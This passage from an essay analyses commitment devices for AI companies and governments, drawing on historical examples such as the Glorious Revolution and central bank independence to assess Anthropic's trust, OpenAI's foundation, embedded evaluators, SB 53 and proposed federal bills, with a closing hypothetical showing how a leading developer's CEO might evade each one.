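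### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Rules that restrain the leader are easiest to agree on while several actors still have a fair chance of leading. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, studied rules that create this uncertainty deliberately. The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Real politicians know who they are, so a veil rule usually works by making it unclear whether they or others will benefit from a decision.

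People writing a long-lasting rule may still favor their short-term interests, even though they don't know their distant ones. At the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787, George Mason argued that wealthy delegates should protect every class because their descendants would end up among the lowest. But many delegates pursued their states' short-term interests anyway. Vermeule explains this by saying that people care much more about the near future, which they can usually predict.

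A company may oppose an oversight rule that starts now but support the same rule if it starts later. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of leading for the next few years and a 30% chance after that. With the earlier insurance numbers (b = 4 and c = 6), oversight is worth −4.0 to it in the first period and +1.0 in the second. If the company values the second period half as much as the first, a rule that starts now is worth −4.0 + 0.5 = −3.5, so the company opposes it. If the rule starts in the second period, it is worth +0.5, so the company supports it.

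Delaying the start of a rule restores some of people's lost uncertainty about whether they will benefit from it. For example, the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the American constitution delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election, so members can't be sure of collecting a rise they vote for.

If AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei believes, delaying a rule by a year or two could make it quite uncertain who will lead when it takes effect. But the delay would leave the most capable models unregulated in the meantime, and it wouldn't persuade a company that expects its lead to be permanent. Vermeule adds that people put in less effort when they have no personal stake in a decision. A delayed rule may therefore face less opposition than an immediate one, but fewer people will work hard to pass it.

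### England after 1689

A well-known case is the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) argues that a ruler can make promises believable either by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting constraints. Reputation tends to fail in wartime, because a ruler who may not survive the year cares little about being able to borrow in ten years. An AI developer that thinks its race is a matter of survival might reason the same way.

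Before 1688, English kings often forced people to lend them money. In 1604–05 the Crown took a one-year loan of £111,891, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the Revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and judges became independent of it. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, which North and Weingast read as a sign that lenders now trusted the government.

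Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, dispute this. They found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, rose and fell with political instability, and moved with Dutch rates. If the new constitution had reassured lenders, rates should have fallen sooner. They also found that government debt stayed low for nearly a century, so the tenfold rise must have started from a very small base.

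Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, offers a narrower defence. He agrees with critics that much of the Bill of Rights of 1689 repeated older claims, but he thinks Parliament gained a new power by granting taxes for short periods. William and Mary's yearly income was about £2.90 million, of which Cox treats £0.69 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.21 million within a year. Discounted by 10% for the wait, that sum was worth £2.01 million, or 69% of the Crown's income, compared with an equivalent share of 7% under James II.

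This arrangement had all four parts. Everyone could see the expiry dates, Parliament controlled the money, the Crown stood to lose most of its income, and the king couldn't extend a tax without Parliament. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. William was at war with France for much of that time, which gave Parliament another reason to raise taxes. Cox's evidence is compatible with that of Sussman and Yafeh, because the arrangement could have made Parliament willing to trust the king with taxes without quickly persuading lenders to accept lower interest.

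### Central banks

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Suppose unemployment is normally 5% and falls by half a percentage point for every point that inflation exceeds expectations. If people expect 2% inflation and the government allows 6%, unemployment falls to 3%. Once people learn to expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%. The country then has higher inflation and no extra jobs, and going back to 2% would temporarily push unemployment up to 7%.

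Many countries responded by handing interest rates to a central bank whose governors the government can't easily dismiss. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared the economies of 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks didn't have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment.

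Economists disagree about whether central bank independence itself causes low inflation. Adam Posen, another economist, argued the same year that countries with financial industries strongly opposed to inflation got both independent banks and low inflation. In developing countries, researchers found little connection between a bank's legal independence and inflation, though countries that often replaced their central bank governors tended to have higher inflation. Sánchez-Cuenca considers the technical case for independence flawed, and objects that independence removes economic decisions from democratic debate.

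If Posen is right, an independent bank can still be useful, but it depends on people outside government who want to keep it. Similarly, journalists and campaigners defended Britain's freedom of information law whenever ministers proposed cuts to it.

### Two commitments that failed

In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which promised a balanced budget by 1991. If the deficit ran too high, automatic spending cuts would follow. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

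Sánchez-Cuenca lists the Act's weaknesses. Congress exempted some crucial programmes from the cuts, and only large overshoots triggered them. Accounting tricks could make the figures look better, so it was harder than it seemed to tell whether the trigger had been met. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the original enforcement mechanism because it relied on an official whom Congress could remove. The biggest weakness was that Congress could change the targets by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 1987.

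India's constitution had much stronger protection, because an ordinary law can't override it and the Supreme Court can strike down laws that conflict with it. But Elster reports that when the court did so, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution. He says Austria's parliament has done much the same. Both parliaments acted within the rules, because a governing party with enough seats could pass an amendment. Mexico's information institute lost its constitutional protection in the same way.

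Requiring a larger majority to change a rule protects it only until someone wins that majority, which a party usually does when it is most powerful. Requiring a second institution's consent is safer. Germany's constitutional court, for example, can reject an amendment that violates basic principles, and India's Supreme Court claimed a similar power in 1973.

### The danger of locking in mistakes

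Binding future people can be unfair to them and can preserve a bad rule. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, considers how a constitution ratified two centuries ago can be compatible with government by consent. American constitutional law recognises the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", which Posner and Vermeule reassessed in *The Yale Law Journal*.

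Vermeule gives a practical reason for letting people revise old rules: later decision-makers know more about how those rules are working. This matters a great deal in AI, where a threshold based on computing power may miss dangerous models within a few years. But incumbents can also use their better information to justify self-serving changes, and outsiders who know less will struggle to tell these from necessary corrections.

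An escape clause is one remedy, and its value depends on who decides when it applies. Suppose a rule has a 20% chance of turning out to be a mistake, and society loses 50 if a mistaken rule is kept and 30 if a good one is abandoned. With no escape clause, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10. If an outside panel always releases the company from a mistaken rule, but also releases it from a good one 25% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.8 × 0.25 × 30 = 6. If the company decides for itself, and abandons every mistaken rule and 90% of good ones, the expected loss rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 30 = 21.6. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause let the company itself judge whether a rival's conduct had triggered it.

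A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. It prevents a bad rule from surviving through neglect, but it makes the commitment much less credible, because an incumbent who dislikes the rule only has to block its renewal. The English Parliament instead put expiry dates on the king's income and left the limits on his power in place, so the king had to ask for renewal. Lawmakers could do the same with a powerful company's permissions. If they couldn't agree on renewal, the permission would lapse and the oversight would continue.

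Scheduled reviews weaken a commitment's credibility less than sunset clauses do, because the rule stays in force unless somebody changes it. Elster knew of no country that had successfully built regular reviews into its constitution. Pennsylvania came close in 1776 with an elected council that would meet every seven years to propose amendments. Poland's 1791 constitution called for a review every 25 years, but the constitution lasted only two years. Opponents also know when a review is coming and can concentrate their lobbying then, so it matters who appoints the reviewers. Still, the commission that British ministers picked in 2015 defended the freedom of information law.

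Flexibility can help a commitment win support and last. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the more credible a commitment is, the harder it is to get people to make it, so a review or an escape clause may win votes that a permanent rule would lose. A rule can also be too strict to last. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped write France's constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. He feared that the French would rebel against the restraint itself.

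Lawmakers can remove much of the conflict by protecting the enforcer more strongly than the details of the rules it enforces. The law makes it hard to dismiss a central bank's governor, for example, but the bank can change interest rates every few weeks.

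## Commitment devices for AI companies and governments

AI companies have adopted several devices meant to hold them to their promises, and lawmakers and researchers have proposed more, including some for governments. A device can restrain a future leader only if outsiders can tell when the promise applies, the enforcer doesn't answer to the leader, the leader would lose more than they gain by breaking the promise, and changing the promise requires someone else's consent. Most existing devices meet one or two of these conditions.

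### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with a public mission and the interests of the people the company affects. This lets directors put safety first but doesn't require it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, with no financial interest in the company, that is meant to push directors in that direction.

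Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that pays nothing but elects four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. Trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

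Anthropic's trustees can't directly stop a model, because the company's share filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a new model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and those directors would have to overrule management. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

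The trust also has to use its powers. One of its four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, so the trust lost its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that the chief executive could break a tie.

Even with every board seat filled, the trust might not control the board in a dispute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, can be rejected by the board's nominating committee, which then puts the decision to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. If the trustees and founders disagreed, the trust would be sure of three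 seats, the founders could fill three, and employees could end up choosing the seventh director.

Changing the trust is difficult, but Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could do so without the trustees, as a "failsafe", and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company hadn't published the trust agreement at that point, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it did so with its October filing. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, can overrule it whenever the employees agree with them.

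He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its chair runs a global health charity, and the other three trustees are a former head of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. They could probably recognise a conflict of interest but might need help recognising a dangerous model.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's other device protects the founders from investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, creates a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, held by a company the seven co-founders own. Public investors share the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

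Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens their financial motive to race. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that the founders would keep their voting power even after giving away 98%. The share structure also means that nobody can buy enough shares to overrule them. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes of their special share split in the same proportions as the public's.

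The arrangement fits the remark Elster quoted, that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. It would help a founder who wanted to pause a profitable model despite angry investors, and it would help investors just as much if they wanted the pause and the founder didn't.

The founders lose control once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days. The board would then split into groups with staggered three-year terms, so an investor who won every vote would still need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of a seven-seat board. If the trust's share disappeared too, directors would still have to follow the public benefit purpose, but nobody independent of the shareholders would choose them.

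### OpenAI's board crisis and what followed

OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A later review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety. The episode is therefore some evidence about whether a board can enforce its decisions, but not about whether it can stop a dangerous model.

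OpenAI's directors had the votes and the legal authority to remove Sam Altman. But Microsoft had offered to hire him and any employees who followed him, and a planned sale of staff shares was at stake. If the board had held firm, it might have been left in charge of an almost empty company. Economists would say that the threat to remove him wasn't credible, because carrying it out would have destroyed what the board was supposed to protect. A possible employee vote at Anthropic would formally give staff the power that OpenAI's staff used informally. But employees own shares and admire their colleagues, so they are poorly suited to enforcing commitments against a popular founder.

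In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26%. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation appoints and removes every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this arrangement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants.

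Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, which makes it awkward for them to act against the business. OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board without a vote. Ordinarily, a staff group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model. The committee has to choose to step in, and outsiders can't easily tell how often it considers doing so. Aprill points out that companies don't have to publish much about their governance.

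The memorandum's main strength is that OpenAI can't change it without a state official's agreement, which makes it the best protected of the company devices. But that protection depends on what the official will accept. An academic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. A company that can threaten to move its jobs and tax payments elsewhere has strong bargaining power.

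### Evaluators inside the company

Boards depend on management for most of what they know. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, could reduce that dependence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

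OpenAI followed a month later, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These agreements have improved visibility more than any other device. For example, readers of METR's October assessment couldn't see the evidence Anthropic removed, but they could see that something was missing, which is much better than an undisclosed edit.

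The power to ask for a delay may matter more than the power to redact. If models improve every few months, a report that appears three months late describes a system the company has already replaced. One remedy is a fixed timetable. If evaluators normally publish every quarter, a missing report warns people without revealing secrets.

AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners. Examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR evaluates Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator with no power over a release depends on someone else to act on its report. Even bank examiners sometimes fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

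### Fines for breaking one's own rules

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a large developer's own published safety framework by seeking up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task in more than 30% of trials, while another says it "may consider" pausing "as appropriate". If both get a result of 45% and keep training, the state has a strong case against the first developer and almost none against the second. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used similarly vague language about important steps such as pausing.

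The law therefore rewards vagueness, although companies wrote vaguely before any fines existed. The reward is also small, because the fine a company avoids is small. At Anthropic's reported revenue run rate of $65 billion, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. A developer that expected a week's delay to cost $100 million would pay the fine unless the state could prove about a hundred violations. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

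Larger fines alone would encourage vague wording, because clear promises would become riskier to make. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying what a framework must include. They could also borrow a rule from insurance law, under which courts usually read an unclear clause against the insurer who wrote it. A developer that wrote "as appropriate" would then risk a court reading the phrase more strictly than the developer intended.

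A company can also weaken its framework and then do what the old version prohibited. It has to publish the change, but it doesn't need permission. If weaker rules took effect only after a waiting period, such as six months, a company couldn't use the change to release a model that was already finished, and critics would have time to object.

### Bills that would give the government a veto

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

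The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a model, but it would be hard for developers to predict when, and for the regulator to show that it was treating them all alike. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer facing a fine can wait for the regulator to lose interest, but one that needs approval can't release its model until the regulator acts. The English Parliament had the same advantage over William and Mary, who had to keep asking it for money.

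A rule about releasing models can miss a company that uses its best model only internally. If the advantage comes from using AI to build better AI, a developer could pull ahead for months without releasing anything. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

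Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed the bill in the summer of 2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, close to a change of president. As with Vermeule's delayed rules, the delay could make the bill easier to pass. But in 18 months, the lead among AI developers could change several times, or one developer could gain a permanent lead.

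All three proposals place the regulator in a department whose head the president can fire. In June 2026 the commerce secretary forced two Anthropic models off the market with a letter, then let them back later that month. A central bank governor has more protection from dismissal. If the goal is to restrain companies on good terms with the White House, the regulator's independence matters more than how many powers it has.

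The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Victims and their lawyers would enforce this rule. A company can't lobby everyone it might injure the way it can lobby a single regulator. Schelling gives the same reason for betting with many people instead of one. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, though, because a bankrupt developer can't pay for the damage.

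*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers who voluntarily accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that left the scheme would lose this protection. That might keep a company that fears lawsuits in the scheme, but a leading developer with enough money to pay the damages could opt out. Developers could also choose the most lenient body, though the proposal includes safeguards meant to prevent this.

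### Rules that depend on a threshold

Any of these laws must specify which companies it covers. A threshold based on computing power or cost is easy to check but goes out of date quickly. The private governance paper estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A $100 million threshold like SB 1047's would cover a model that costs just over that amount today, but not an equally capable one that costs $10 million next year.

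Thresholds can also become too broad, because a fixed limit on computing power eventually covers ordinary models from small firms if the frontier keeps moving. They can be wrong from the start, too. According to the paper, thresholds written before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from training after the main run, would have missed some of the best systems.

The paper's alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model, covering everything a frontier developer builds, including systems it uses only internally. That closes some loopholes, but someone still has to decide which companies count. A leading company would concentrate its lobbying on the power to update the threshold for coverage, since raising a number attracts much less attention than repealing a law.

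### Promises made before anyone has won

Some proposals would have AI developers make commitments before they know which of them will lead. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a contract in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Signing costs a company almost nothing at the time, because most companies will never owe anything.

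Suppose a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the promise applies to annual profit above $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe 20% of $0.8 trillion, or $160 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue run rate in the summer of 2026 was about a twentieth of the threshold.

No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. OpenAI was far from reaching the cap, but investors were already taking it into account when they valued the company, and some had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. A company can therefore drop a windfall clause long before its profits are large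 enough to trigger it.

Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their own shares, and Lichtenberg reports that the company has put about 5% of its stock in a Public Benefit Fund. Unlike payments under a windfall clause, these gifts wouldn't rise as a share of profits if Anthropic came to dominate the economy. Both kinds of commitment distribute money, but the danger of an unchecked leader is mostly about power, and a company could pay everything it owed under a windfall clause while refusing every inspection.

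OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI is not known to have invoked this promise.

OpenAI's charter promises to assist a safety-conscious rival that is likely to succeed. That is a remarkable promise for a company to make, but it is a weak commitment device. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival meets the conditions, nobody else can enforce the promise, and breaking it would bring little more than embarrassment. A company with a great deal of money at stake will easily find some fault in a competitor's values. A better version would name a panel to judge rivals and define "assist" in advance, for instance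 as lending computing power or staff.

A reciprocal pause pledge asks every signatory to do the same thing, so it avoids the question of whose values are better. In September 2026, state legislators asked the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework, which would be such a pledge. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that the framework shouldn't replace legislation, but that they expected AI to move faster than governments could. The White House accord of the same month isn't such a pledge, because it has no penalties or speed limits.

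Companies could make a pledge to pause more credible by depositing money that they would lose if caught cheating with a third party. In the earlier two-company game, each company gained 1 by proceeding instead of pausing, whatever its rival did. If inspectors would catch a cheat half the time, a deposit worth more than 2 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Deterring a leader that expects a permanent advantage would take a far larger deposit, so companies would have to agree to it early. They would also need inspectors who could detect secret training, and a clear rule for when the pause ends.

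### Binding a government with powerful AI

Courts can enforce a company's promises, but a government controls the people who carry out court orders, and other states can't usefully sue it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two researchers worry about preventive war, in which a rival attacks early because it expects to be helpless later.

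A promise reassures a rival only if a government that planned to break it would be unwilling to make it. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 500 by exploiting its advantage and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. Rivals know this, so they learn nothing from the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because the AI that makes the promise important also makes any ordinary penalty small compared with the gain from breaking it.

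The type shift problem resembles the question of whether power changes what leaders want. A president's promise may fall to a successor with different aims, or the same president may become more aggressive as domination starts to look possible. Reputational damage is also an unusually weak penalty here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries can punish a betrayal only if the United States still needs something from them.

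Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that decisive AI is possible, a 50% chance that America gets it first, and a 40% chance that America would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined risk to its independence is 10%. If restraint measures cut the 40% to 20%, the combined risk falls to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. If the rival is certain that decisive AI is possible and that America will get it first, the same measures still leave a 20% risk.

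Proposed measures include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into models' behaviour specifications, and changes to war powers and to the staff who handle the systems. Another proposal is "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make an attack difficult or impossible. Some of the ideas, such as escrow and systems that degrade automatically, depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. No government has adopted a programme of this kind.

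Independent inspectors are a more familiar device. American agencies have inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse and report to Congress as well as to the agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. An inspector for military AI would need at least a fixed term and a way to be reinstated after an unlawful dismissal.

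Requirements for legislative approval can also be evaded. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to end hostilities within about 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration continued its air campaign in Libya past that limit by arguing that it didn't amount to "hostilities". A president could make the same argument even more easily about a cyberattack by AI agents, since no American soldiers would need to be nearby.

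Funding limits are harder than other rules to evade by redefining terms. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so that no president can keep one without renewed approval. Congress could fund the computing power behind military AI in the same way, letting the money lapse unless it votes to renew it. This would do little if the president's party controlled Congress and chose not to scrutinize the programs, or if the systems became so cheap to run that the funding no longer mattered.

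### A leader who wants out in 2028

Suppose that in March 2028 one developer has a lead that its chief executive expects to keep. Its safety framework requires safeguards that would take four more months, and she thinks the delay would cost $20 billion. The company has a trust like Anthropic's, embedded evaluators, a pause pledge, a windfall clause and a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter. It is subject to SB 53, and Congress has passed a law requiring approval before release.

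She starts with the framework because the company wrote it. Changing it takes four board votes, and the trust's four directors refuse. The founders wait until the designated director's term ends, reject the trust's nominee and let the employees vote. Most employees own shares and trust her, so they choose someone who agrees with her, and the board approves the change by four votes to three. If the employees had feared the model, they would have chosen someone who sided with the trust, and the change would have failed.

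SB 53 doesn't stop her, because the company published the weaker framework before acting on it. If its lawyers made a mistake, the fine is $1 million. She leaves the pause pledge by announcing that a foreign rival isn't complying, which nobody can disprove in time. The charter promise doesn't apply, because her company is in the lead and she thinks no other developer is safety-conscious enough to help. The windfall clause doesn't apply either, because the company's profits are far below the threshold.

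The evaluators see all of this and write a report. The company redacts the parts about its research methods, and the rest comes out weeks later. The report can't delay the model, but the regulator reads it and refuses to approve the release. The regulator's veto is the first device that costs her anything close to $20 billion, and it works partly because the evaluators told the regulator where to look.

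If a regulator delays the release of a model, the company's chief executive has two ways round it. She can use the model internally to build the next one, unless the law covers that too. Or she can tell the president that a delay will hand the lead to China, as industry figures did in May 2026. If the regulator works for the commerce secretary, the president may be able to end the delay with a telephone call. If the regulator's head has a fixed term and the law requires published reasons, the president has to dismiss the head publicly or persuade Congress to change the law.

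A president who wants to escape these commitments faces the obstacles in a different order. He can, without any other institution's consent, revoke his own memorandum on military AI in an afternoon, dismiss the inspectors, and have his lawyers say that no hostilities are taking place. But he needs Congress to pass funding by the next deadline, and if an opposing party holds either house, he has to bargain. His successor, whom voters will choose that November, will also be free of any constraints he has removed.

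The table lists the devices as they stood in early December 2026.

| Device | Status | Binds | Enforcer | How a leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | In force | Management, through four of seven directors | Trustees | Employee vote on one seat; founders and employees acting together |
| Anthropic's founders' share | In force | Public investors | The seven founders | Lapses when fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
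| OpenAI Foundation and safety committee | In force | OpenAI's business | Foundation directors, with state attorneys general behind them | Persuade the attorneys general to change the terms |
| METR staff at Anthropic | In force since October 2026 | Anthropic | None beyond publicity | End the arrangement, redact |
| OpenAI's four assessors | In force since November 2026 | OpenAI | None beyond publicity | Narrow the scope, redact, ask for delays |
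| SB 53 | In force | Large developers | State of California | Write vague promises, weaken the framework first, or pay |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Proposed | Frontier developers | Regulator in the Commerce Department; injured parties under SAFE AI | Pressure the president, cut the budget, repeal |
| Private oversight for legal protection | Proposed | Developers that opt in | Private bodies under government supervision | Opt out and accept the lawsuits |
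| Windfall clause | No known signatory | Any signatory with enormous profits | Courts, under contract | Restructure before profits reach the threshold |
| OpenAI's charter promise | Made in 2018, never known to be invoked | OpenAI | OpenAI | Decide that no rival qualifies |
| Reciprocal pause pledge | Proposed | Every signatory | Third-party inspectors, perhaps holding deposits | Claim that a rival cheated |
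| Inspectors general | In force for American agencies | Government agencies | Inspectors, who report to Congress | Dismiss them |
| Legislative approval of force | In force, often contested | The president | Congress | Argue that the action isn't covered |
| Two-year limit on army funding | In force; not extended to AI | The president | Congress | Win a friendly majority |
| Public promises of restraint towards other states | Proposed | A government with powerful AI | Voters and other states | Break the promise once the advantage is secure |
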